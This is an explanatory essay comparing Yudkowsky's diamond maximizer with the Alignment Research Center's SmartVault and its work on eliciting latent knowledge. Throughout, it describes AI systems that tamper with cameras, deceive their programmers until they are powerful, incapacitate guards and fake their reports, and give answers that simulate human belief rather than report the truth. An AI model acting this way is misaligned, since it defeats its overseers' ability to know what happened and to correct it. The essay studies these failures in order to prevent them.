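# The diamond in ARC's SmartVault and the diamond maximizer

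## The diamond maximizer: a simple goal that is hard to attach to the world

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. It concerns a hypothetical agent whose only goal is for the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. The agent receives only data from a camera or other instrument and has to infer everything else, which raises the question of how its goal can be about diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds. The SmartVault, a later thought experiment in a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also involves a diamond seen through a camera. An AI runs the vault that holds the diamond, and the video may still show the diamond after thieves have taken it.

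The earlier problem comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asked for a description of a program that, on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may use unlimited computing power, so it does not have to be efficient or practical. Choosing diamond removes most of the difficulty of specifying the goal, because diamond has an exact definition and nobody can write one for a good human life. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons.

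Yudkowsky turns this definition into a utility function, which gives each possible history of the universe a number that the agent tries to make as high as it can. The number is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with time measured as relativity requires. Other exact definitions would also work, as long as nothing that people would refuse to call a diamond gets the top score.

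Yudkowsky holds that the problem remains extremely hard even with these generous concessions. If he is right, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason alignment is difficult. A still easier version puts the agent's computer outside the physical world it acts on and removes any other agents that might predict its behavior. Yudkowsky thinks the main difficulty left in this version is ontology identification. An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a person or an AI uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to a human concept such as "diamond".

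A year earlier, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already used diamond as an example in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They imagined scoring an agent by how much diamond its environment holds after it has acted, then raised the hard question of how to count atoms in a world-model that consists of computer programs.

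### AIXI and the webcam

The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its surroundings. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what the agent will observe next. Part of each observation is a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

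Before any evidence comes in, shorter programs count for more. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes what follows. The agent discards every program whose predictions turn out wrong. It considers every possible sequence of actions up to some fixed horizon, computes the reward that the surviving programs predict on average, and takes the first action of the best sequence. In symbols, it looks for the action sequence a with the highest value of

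V(a) = Σ w(p) · R(p, a),

where the sum runs over the surviving programs p, w(p) is the weight of a program, and R(p, a) is the total reward that the program outputs when it receives those actions. By this standard nothing can beat it: averaged over all computable environments with these weights, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the result, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t, and since the diamond problem grants any amount of computing power, that variant is fair game.

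Someone who wanted AIXI-tl to maximize diamond would naturally replace R(p, a) with D(p, a), the amount of diamond in the world that program p describes. R is easy to read because every program writes its predicted reward in an agreed place and format, but programs don't have to record the amount of diamond that way. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website where Yudkowsky published the diamond maximizer, traces the difficulty to the fact that AIXI requires only that a program's outputs match the bits from the webcam. A program that predicts those bits well presumably contains some representation of the world, perhaps one that is accurate down to the atom, but that representation could take any form, and there is no general rule for getting a count of carbon atoms from an arbitrary program.

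The article gives an extreme example of this problem. A successful program might simulate a large universe, find an advanced civilization in it, and give that civilization a reason to predict the webcam's next bits. A function that extracted the amount of real diamond from this program would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, interpret its thoughts, and rely on someone there having already worked out how much diamond exists outside. A general rule would have to handle even this far-fetched case, because AIXI's hypotheses include all programs.

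Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since widened the range of goals that an AIXI-like agent can have. They replaced the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function and proved that an optimal policy still exists. However, these utility functions score histories of actions and percepts (whatever arrives through the agent's sensors). The agent can therefore have goals about what it does and senses, but still not about the diamond in the world outside.

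Instead of D, one could reward the agent for pictures of diamonds. AIXI can pursue that goal because it is a function of the webcam's data. But in Arbital's example, the agent builds a second machine in its environment that takes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. The agent's score rises, though the amount of diamond in the universe may not change. This is sensor tampering, which means changing what an instrument shows without bringing about the state it is meant to show.

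Tampering with a camera was thus part of the diamond problem years before the SmartVault. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein expected very capable reward maximizers in general to find clever ways to seize their own observation channel. They thought punishing the attempts would not help, because it would give the agent a reason to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough not to need to.

### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

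If the goal has to be about the world, the designers must connect the word "diamond" to the world, and they can fail in two ways. Arbital calls the first problem unknown substrate, meaning that the designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something physicists have yet to find. The second problem is unknown representation, where the designers know exactly what a diamond is but don't know how the agent's model represents diamonds. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, describes the two problems as an unknown territory and an unknown map.

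In the tutorial, a programmer shows the AI graphite and a diamond through its webcam and notes which parts of the model become active. When the AI revises its model to save computation, the programmer has to identify the relevant parts again. According to Arbital, this kind of failure is likely to come first, since an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, divides the problem further, treating ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

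Unknown substrate is the more exotic trouble, but it is easier to state exactly, and both articles use it for their main worked example.

### AIXI-atomic

Suppose the designers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They can't read arbitrary programs, so they build an agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only programs they can read. Each of its hypotheses simulates a universe of classical atoms, with up to 10^100 particles spread over up to 10^50 light-years, and all the simulations use the same format. In that format, the number 6 marks a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is then trivial, because the utility function only has to look for 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

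Arbital gives the designers some help they would not have in reality. The classical rules are patched to reproduce every phenomenon observed so far, and the agent can translate simulated photons striking its webcam into webcam data. The agent then proceeds as AIXI does. It weights the simulated universes by how well they fit its observations, computes the expected amount of diamond after each possible action, and picks the action with the highest expected amount.

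AIXI-atomic may start well at filling the universe with diamond, but then it encounters the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A physicist would give up the old theory, but AIXI-atomic can't because it has no hypotheses in which atoms have parts. It has to find the simplest universe of classical atoms that would produce these observations. That universe probably contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam.

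On that hypothesis, everything the agent has ever observed is a simulation, and real carbon, the kind its utility function counts, exists only in the outer universe where the giant computer is. So the agent chooses its actions to maximize diamond in that universe. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

The tutorial shows why widening the agent's hypotheses to include quantum universes is not enough. If the utility function finds no 6s in a quantum universe, it returns zero there whatever the agent does. Because all outcomes in those universes have the same utility, they influence the agent's choices no more than if it had assigned them zero probability, however probable they are. The agent still acts for the sake of the tiny remaining chance that it lives in a universe of fundamental atoms.

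The designers wanted the agent, when it learned about nuclei, to conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital uses the name "utility rebinding" for the problem of reattaching the terms of a utility function to the right things after the agent's model of the world changes.

Rebinding sometimes requires a decision that the facts don't settle. An agent that once counted plain "carbon" will discover that some carbon nuclei have eight neutrons, while most have six. Someone must then decide whether the heavier kind counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon with any number of neutrons, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. The choice seems arbitrary for carbon. Arbital compares it with deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person, where people may know the facts about the animal's brain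 and still have to decide how much the animal matters.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already proposed a method for changes of this kind. In ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call it the first write-up of ontology identification that they know of. An agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. His method maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. This map, φ, is fitted so that either model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible, and the old utility function U then applies to new states as U∘φ.

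De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor, and which learns that the corridor has five squares, not four. The best map from ten runs matched the new right end to the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent kept its goal. This is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Arbital later claimed that nobody had even a candidate formula for utility rebinding, which is a little unfair to de Blanc's method but fair for anything as large as a universe.

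### Ways of pointing at a diamond

Arbital's suggestions for progress begin with the form of the hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are unreadable because they can be any program, while AIXI-atomic's are readable but too rigid. Perhaps some language can express an explanation for any observations and still keep its contents where a utility function can find them. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how variables change over time, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities attached. In a rich enough language of this kind, the hypothesis that best explains the world might already contain diamond as a category, number 803,844 on a list that the designers know how to read. But if the language has no natural way to describe the real world, which was also a problem for AIXI-atomic, the best hypothesis may be a network that simulates some other program,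 with the diamonds inside that program, where the utility function can't find them.

Even with a readable language, the designers need a way to identify the right category. They could describe its structure as an object with six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, bound by shared electrons to four objects of the same kind in a tetrahedral arrangement. A search program would look for whatever fits that description, and would run again each time the model changed. The designers wouldn't need to know the category's number in advance, but they would need a good guess about how the model will represent carbon, which is difficult for realistic agents. An agent with limited computing power would model an aircraft in terms of wings and use atoms only for problems like chemistry, so most of the objects in its model would contain no atoms. Arbital reports that nobody has worked out how probability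 should operate on such multi-level maps, even with infinite computing power.

Another approach is to show the agent many pictures, labeled by whether they show diamonds, and define the goal as whatever causes the pictures with the diamond label. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the example of teaching an agent that a strawberry is a nearby cause of a certain pattern of pixels. If the agent instead learns that a strawberry is the pattern itself, it may pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of its webcam. Yudkowsky proposes a toy version of the problem, which he still considers pretty difficult. The task is to find an algorithm that is able to fool its own senses but can be shown to pursue the actual object anyway.

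But a picture of a diamond has many causes. The tutorial lists the photons that bounced off the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it, and the laws of physics. Several well-chosen sets of examples might narrow these down to the stone, but it is an open question which sets would also exclude every other white sparkly thing. Arbital adds a stranger objection, which it credits to Paul Christiano, later the first author of the ARC report. An agent that can reason about distant superintelligences would have to consider that one of them might be simulating exact copies of it. The superintelligence's decision to run those simulations could make almost anything the most probable cause of what the agent sees.

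The labels raise a more practical difficulty, because they have causes too. In the example from Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a strawberry comes from a farm, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person looks at it and classifies it. Every step in that chain correlates with the label "strawberry", including the second person's opinion. An agent that learned to produce the opinion would match the training labels as well as one that learned to produce the fruit, and would match them better where that person had made a mistake.

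## How the SmartVault works and how its reports about the diamond can fail

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). They can stop even very sophisticated thieves when used in the right combinations. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them.

Christiano and colleagues describe a SmartVault built around a learned model called the predictor. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the video that would follow. People watch some of these forecasts and judge how good each outcome looks. They can do this even when the actions are too complicated to follow. Another model learns to predict their judgments. A planner searches through many action sequences, and the SmartVault carries out the one whose forecast gets the best predicted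 judgment.

Two invented plans show how this can fail. Plan A locks the vault. It keeps the diamond inside with probability 0.90, and the camera shows a diamond with the same probability. Plan B puts a screen playing a video of the diamond in front of the camera. The diamond stays with probability only 0.20, but the camera shows one with probability 0.99. If people approve of any footage that shows the diamond, plan B scores 0.99 and plan A scores 0.90, so the planner chooses plan B.

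The predictor forecast the video correctly and the planner found the plan with the best video, so no part of the machine has malfunctioned. A more thorough search would only find more plans like B.

### What the predictor knows

The forecast for plan B can be right only if something in the predictor's computation registers the screen. A model that didn't register the screen would often forecast an empty pedestal, because the thieves get the diamond in most outcomes. This is why Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge and use informal criteria. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact and help explain why the model predicts well.

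*Is ELK enough?*, a post on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), describes a hypothetical "lazy" predictor that tracks only what helps it predict the video. Once the sensors permanently show a false scene, the real diamond's position no longer affects the video. The predictor can then stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the one in the picture. Even a perfect translation of its beliefs would then give the answer "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, even if the real one is gone.

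Asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors would still expose plan B. The post then describes a harder plan, in which the AI builds a smarter AI. The predictor can't predict what the smarter AI will do, only that the video will look normal, so even the question about tampering might get a misleading answer. In the comments, the post's author came to see these cases as a problem for systems that can't also inspect the planner, which may contain the information the predictor dropped.

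The owner could install a second camera or send in a guard. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor, or might incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

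*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes a better case for extra sensors. If the planner's score ignores some of them, the planner gains nothing by faking their readings, so the owner can compare them with the rest and look for a mismatch. But readers of the post pointed out that a well-placed screen in front of two cameras would fool both, even if the planner only needed to fool one. An outside thief, unlike the planner, may also have a reason to fool all the sensors. And if the owner redesigns the system whenever the check catches something, the redesigns start to favor systems that pass the check, so the owner can safely use the check as an alarm only once or a few times.

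### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's alternative is to ask the model by adding a reporter, a second output stage that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. The designers train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

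To test that hope on paper, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, or Bayes net, the kind of model Arbital had suggested for readable hypotheses. One variable might represent the voltage on a wire, and another whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier video and the actions, calculates the probabilities of the others, and uses these to predict the later video.

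ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. In ARC's example, the predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z) that records what is there. The human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the human variable to match, without using the video.

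The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's own reasoning on them, and gives the answer that a person would have reached. For the two invented plans, assuming that the predictor still tracks the real diamond and that people believe what they see, the answers are:

| Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | 0.90 | 0.20 |
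| The camera shows a diamond | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Direct translator's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Human simulator's answer to the same question | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If the planner ranked plans by the reporter's answers, it would choose plan A with the direct translator. With the human simulator, it would choose plan B, as it would without a reporter.

If z is the predictor's full picture of an outcome and v(z) is the video and actions in it, the direct translator computes T(z), where T turns the predictor's variables into human ones. The human simulator computes H(v(z)), where H is human inference. Training can favor the translator only in cases where T(z) and H(v(z)) differ and the label agrees with T(z). But the designers chose the training cases because people could tell what had happened in them, so a person would believe the truth in every case, and both reporters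 get a perfect score.

Labeling errors make the human simulator fit the training data better than the direct translator, as in Arbital's strawberry example, because the human simulator reproduces the errors and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues work out that the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000 if the reporter needs 10,000 examples, and around one in a billion if it needs a billion.

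ARC's researchers think care could reduce label errors that far. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. The researchers set label errors aside for most of their report because perfect labels would still leave the tie.

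Extra sensors would reveal some tampering, but they don't guarantee honest reports. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers showing labelers readings from sensors that the predictor never has to forecast. The reporter could learn to predict those readings too, and answer as a person who had seen all of them would.

The owner might instead ask another AI to design an experiment, such as an X-ray of the room, that would show whether something is wrong. That AI could stage new tampering and present it as a discovery, so the owner would have to trust only short experiments. But a system that spends longer hiding its tampering can also make that tampering take longer to uncover. The most thoroughly faked room might then pass the test more easily than a room with no tampering.

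### Three attempts at better data

Christiano and colleagues conduct this kind of argument as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail, along with the bad reporter that training might produce there. The builder can reply that this scenario contradicts itself, or that training would produce the honest reporter instead. If neither reply works, the researchers reject the method, even if the breaker's world is improbable.

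ARC set this worst-case standard because it fears that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano had described a similar approach in *My research methodology*, arguing that finding one story about how an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding an alignment method that survives such scrutiny at 25–50%.

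Under this standard, ARC claims only that the failures in its counterexamples are possible, so a method that loses the game might still work on every AI that anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tidy Bayes nets are unrealistic, but they argue that real systems probably do some reasoning of this kind and that messier reasoning is unlikely to make honesty easier to train.

The builder's first improvement is to take labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A human operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the viewer is now wrong, while the direct translator is right.

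The breaker replies with a better simulator that reasons like a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It can match the operator's labels because the operator's tricks use only ideas that people have. A superhuman SmartVault could corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands. The direct translator would report this attack and the simulator would miss it, but no operator could have staged it for the training data.

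So the builder tries to extend what people understand. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until the operator knew about transistors too. Debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge, is one of several proposals for keeping such assistants honest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work.

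The remaining problem is that human science might need far more computation than the predictor's training did to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors and doesn't require anyone to understand the result, whereas human science proceeds by steps that people can follow. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

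ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than the unsafe system, because otherwise people would have a reason to build the unsafe one. Within that limit, the assistants may not discover everything the predictor has learned. A simulator that uses the best understanding people could reach with those resources will pass every training case but miss an attack that this understanding doesn't cover.

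The builder's last proposal, called imitative generalization, is for people to adopt the best-predicting model themselves. A search looks for the change to human beliefs that would let people, with AI help, predict the video best. People then use the new model to operate the vault and label what happens. This would work if the search added the missing facts about transistors and kept the concepts "diamond" and "robber".

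But the best model may have no variable for either. People could then predict the video without being able to tell whether the diamond was there. It could be worse if a variable called "diamond" remained but its meaning changed, because the labelers might not notice.

The search has no reason to put the missing variable back. It looks for a model that is plausible and predicts well, which in simplified form means a high value of

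log P(model) + log P(video | model).

In an earlier version of the argument, from *My research methodology*, Christiano imagines a model that simulates atoms and reads the video data off the simulated computer. Adding a statement about how the atoms relate to familiar things, such as which of them make up the diamond, lowers the first term, because a longer set of claims is less likely to be true. It doesn't raise the second, because the model already predicted the video without it, so the search leaves the statement out. Christiano noticed that such a model is impossible, since no computer can simulate in full atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself. He kept the argument because a model that is merely simpler or more alien than ours would cause the same problem.

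This leads ARC to the problem of ontology identification. People have a model that predicts well and must find the diamond in it, much as the designers of the diamond maximizer had to find diamond in programs that predicted a webcam's output. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model and a human's.

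Christiano and colleagues don't regard finding the right correspondence between the model and human concepts as hopeless. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Working out the universe's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we could run the code and watch ourselves walking around in it, we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to us. However, they lack an account of how people would recognize the right correspondence in whatever model they were given. If a search accepts any mapping whose answers look right to people, it may return the human simulator again. In its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem and that training probably has to take account of the model's internal structure.

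### The same problem in the Game of Life

The example of a diamond and cameras leaves many details vague, so Christiano and colleagues also set the problem in John Conway's Game of Life, where they can state everything exactly. The world is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays live, a dead cell with three live neighbors becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

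The humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain the changing totals by imagining objects. Object A has size 4 and stays still, while object D has size 5 and moves diagonally. When two objects collide, they turn into something "active", which grows and shrinks at random and sometimes decays into an A or throws off a D. An object D is really a glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels across the grid, but the humans know it only by its behavior.

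The predictor, by contrast, represents the world as cells. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that don't fit the totals seen so far, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. The reporter then has to answer questions about the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time.

To do this, the direct translator needs a stored copy of the cell pattern for each object. It looks for the pattern in each surviving history s and adds up the probabilities p(s) of the histories that contain it:

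T = Σ p(s) · [1 if s has the pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0].

The human simulator works out the totals c(s) that people would see in each history. It then uses the probability h that a person would give to the object after seeing them:

H = Σ p(s) · h(object | c(s)).

If another arrangement of cells produced the same totals as a glider, H would count it as an object D, but T would not.

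The translator stores patterns, which take up space in proportion to the number of cells in them. The simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect these to grow more slowly than the patterns do. In an invented example, the translator takes up n bits for a pattern of n cells, and the simulator takes up 10,000 + 10√n bits. At 1,000 cells, the translator takes up 1,000 bits and the simulator about 10,300, but at a million cells, the translator takes up a million bits and the simulator only 20,000. A training process that selects for simpler programs would then produce the human simulator.

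The result depends on the patterns having no short description. A million cells arranged in a regular lattice would take very few bits to store, so the translator would keep its advantage. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that a real AI would differ from us as neatly as cells differ from objects. But their standard requires only one possible world in which the wrong reporter is simpler, and large irregular patterns are enough for that.

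For large enough objects, the human simulator could be faster than the translator as well as shorter. The translator has to compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would observe a world of larger objects more coarsely, so the simulator's work would grow more slowly.

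## What the two diamond problems share and where they differ

Christiano and his colleagues at ARC cite three earlier works on ontology identification: de Blanc's paper on ontological crises, Soares's paper on world-models, and Arbital's article built around the diamond maximizer. They ask readers who find ELK important to give significant credit to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers took an interest in the problem long before ARC did. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". After talking with other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the focus differed enough to justify a new name, and that a new name would mean more to people who work on machine learning.

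Any link between the two diamonds is undocumented. ARC may have picked a diamond to refer to Yudkowsky's problem, or because people keep diamonds in vaults.

Christiano and colleagues also relate ELK to neighboring problems. John Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the things an agent's model infers but never observes. They consider it essentially equivalent to ontology identification. The problem of generalizable environmental goals is to define rewards that depend on the environment rather than on observations of it, and an honest reporter would be one way to do that. Yudkowsky's "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", the source of the strawberry example, describes essentially the same failure as the human simulator. Yudkowsky worries mostly about mistakes in the labels, while ARC worries more that a model of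 a human may be easier to learn than a translation.

### Finding the diamond in a model built to predict

In both problems, the designers start with a model that has only been shown to predict an instrument's readings, and the diamond is only one cause of those readings. To extract information about the diamond from the model, the maximizer needs D(p, a), the count of real diamond, and the vault's owner needs T(z), the direct translation. Nobody knows how to find either function for an arbitrary model.

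Each function also has a tempting substitute that uses only the observations. For the maximizer, the substitute is the amount of diamond in the picture, and for the vault, it is the human simulator's H(v(z)). A system that used either substitute to choose its actions would have a reason to tamper with the camera.

Both D and T assume that the model contains the information they extract, but the lazy predictor in *Is ELK enough?* has dropped that information. The post does not call the problem impossible, because in each of its examples some further question would expose the plan. However, the owner may never know when to stop asking.

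One commenter replies that ELK is only meant to reveal what the AI knows, and that an AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know. This argument holds if the same system plans and predicts. A separate planner may have information that the predictor lacks, just as a plagiarist knows where an essay came from and its reader may not. The commenter therefore imagines a planner, predictor and reporter that share most of their layers, so that the reporter has access to nearly all the relevant information.

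The gap looks wider for the diamond maximizer because its goal covers diamond in places that may never affect its webcam, whereas the vault's owner cares about one stone. A model could predict the webcam perfectly without representing those places, and D could not then count the diamond there.

### Pursuing a goal and answering a question

The formula D would be the maximizer's goal, so the agent would fill the universe with anything D mistakenly counted as diamond. The SmartVault's reporter only has to answer a question, and a person can decide what to do with the answer. This difference is smaller than it looks, because ARC hopes the answers can eventually help define a goal for a powerful AI.

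Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work without anyone asking the AI which future is good. A person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now. For example, they might have eaten if the AI locks the door but missed a meal if it doesn't. The person would rather hand decisions to the version who has eaten. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice, and this continues through a long chain of people. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

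Each choice in the chain requires only plain facts about what happened to someone. Small errors could still build up along the chain and lead to a terrible outcome. ARC's researchers consider this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already take it without AI when their daily choices shape who they become.

Yudkowsky asks for a formula that may use unlimited computing power, whereas ARC asks for a way to train a neural network with a realistic amount of it. The designers of a network don't write T themselves, so it matters a lot which reporter is easier to learn. ARC also assumes less about what is inside the network, which may contain nothing that resembles a world-model, or may contain a learned process that does further learning of its own. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK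 or 5%.

The move to trained networks is relevant to an old complaint in the comments under Arbital's article. A reader argued that the difficulty came from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define, the reader said, that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify what diamond is in it. The reader called this an obvious dead end for real goals, and almost as obvious a dead end for diamonds.

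The reader preferred to let the AI learn what words refer to from its perceptions, so that the process that first taught it the meaning of "programmer" could teach it again after its model of physics changed. Arbital had used that word to show how the problem might return. An AI that is unsure what counts as diamond could ask its programmers, but it would have to find them first. If its goals describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may not find them once its model of the universe contains only quantum fields.

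In the SmartVault, nobody specifies where the diamond is in the model, and the reporter learns what the question means from examples. The problem remains because the human simulator fits the same examples, so learning from perceptions doesn't remove the difficulty. But the reader seems right about AIXI-atomic, which goes wrong because its designers fixed the format of its hypotheses in advance. The reader also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world was a problem, and objected mainly to this way of describing it.

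Arbital focuses on utility rebinding in an agent that keeps learning. ARC starts with an already trained predictor and looks for a way to translate it. Christiano and colleagues call this mostly a difference of framing, which seems fair. They note that a real predictor might need several rounds of training on increasingly sophisticated plans, and each round could change what the reporter has to translate.

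The two problems also differ less over physics than their examples suggest. AIXI-atomic fails when it meets quantum mechanics, and one of ARC's examples is an AI that models the world as vibrating strings while people think in terms of particles. But ARC's researchers don't consider such a deep mismatch very likely, and Arbital also expected changes in representation to cause trouble first. If a physical mismatch did occur, ARC's researchers think it might be relatively easy to handle, because people could trace how the new structures make up the old ones.

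In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", ARC worries most about mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones that don't fit a neat hierarchy of larger and smaller things. ARC saw some structures in the large language models of 2021 that people could recognize and many that they couldn't. It suspected that some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation in human terms.

### One diamond or any diamond

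The maximizer's formula has to give a number for every possible universe, including one full of carbon-14. ARC, by contrast, restricts itself to narrow elicitation, which covers only plain questions that someone who knew what had happened could answer unambiguously. Its researchers think there is a good chance this is enough for safety. By the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI that avoids unclear cases loses little.

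Christiano and colleagues call it a central example of undetectable robbery when a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. A good reporter must reveal this. One of their border cases is a diamond whose atoms someone has slowly swapped for new carbon atoms over many years.

Yudkowsky's definition implies a different verdict, because it makes no difference where the bonded carbon atoms are or which atoms they happen to be. Suppose the thief leaves an equally good diamond in place of a fake. The owner has still lost the stone that the vault was supposed to protect, but the universe contains as much diamond as before. If the thief made the replacement out of charcoal, it contains more, and a maximizer would favor the theft. For a few cases of this kind, the two standards give these results:

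| What happens | Diamond in the universe | Is the original diamond still in the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes it and leaves a glass copy | Unchanged | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a new diamond made from charcoal | More | No |
| Someone replaces its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms, discarding the old ones | About the same | Border case |
| Someone grinds it to dust and leaves the dust in the vault | Slightly less | Border case |
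| Someone burns it | Less | No |

The maximizer's goal concerns a kind of material, while the vault's owner cares about one particular object, whose identity depends on its history. ARC illustrates this with a chair and an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. If someone asks the AI at 7:06 whether this is the chair they were sitting on at 7:05, it should say yes, because the fact that it is the same chair explains why it looks the same.

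If somebody secretly replaced the chair with one picked to match, it looks the same because of that choice. It would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This would still be wrong if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even though it may be unclear whether the result is the same chair.

The diamond's border case can be treated the same way. Once its atoms have been replaced over years, there may be no right answer to whether it is the same diamond, but the answer to whether it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is clearly no.

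Christiano and colleagues give a similar account of a strawberry that an AI makes on a plate from scratch. They expect narrow elicitation to settle whether the object came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. They don't expect it to settle whether that arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry. They contrast tracing the object's history with learning to classify patterns of atoms as strawberries, which is close to what Yudkowsky's definition does for diamond. A pattern is enough for the maximizer because its goal doesn't depend on where the carbon has been.

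### Extending the word "diamond"

A reporter that doesn't try to settle border cases still has to recognize where they begin. Alex Flint argued that this may bring back the questions about human values that ARC had hoped to avoid. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, written in response to ARC's request for feedback, sets two requirements for any automatic method of finding a concept like "diamond" in a predictor. The resulting reporter must never answer yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy ones that people can label perfectly.

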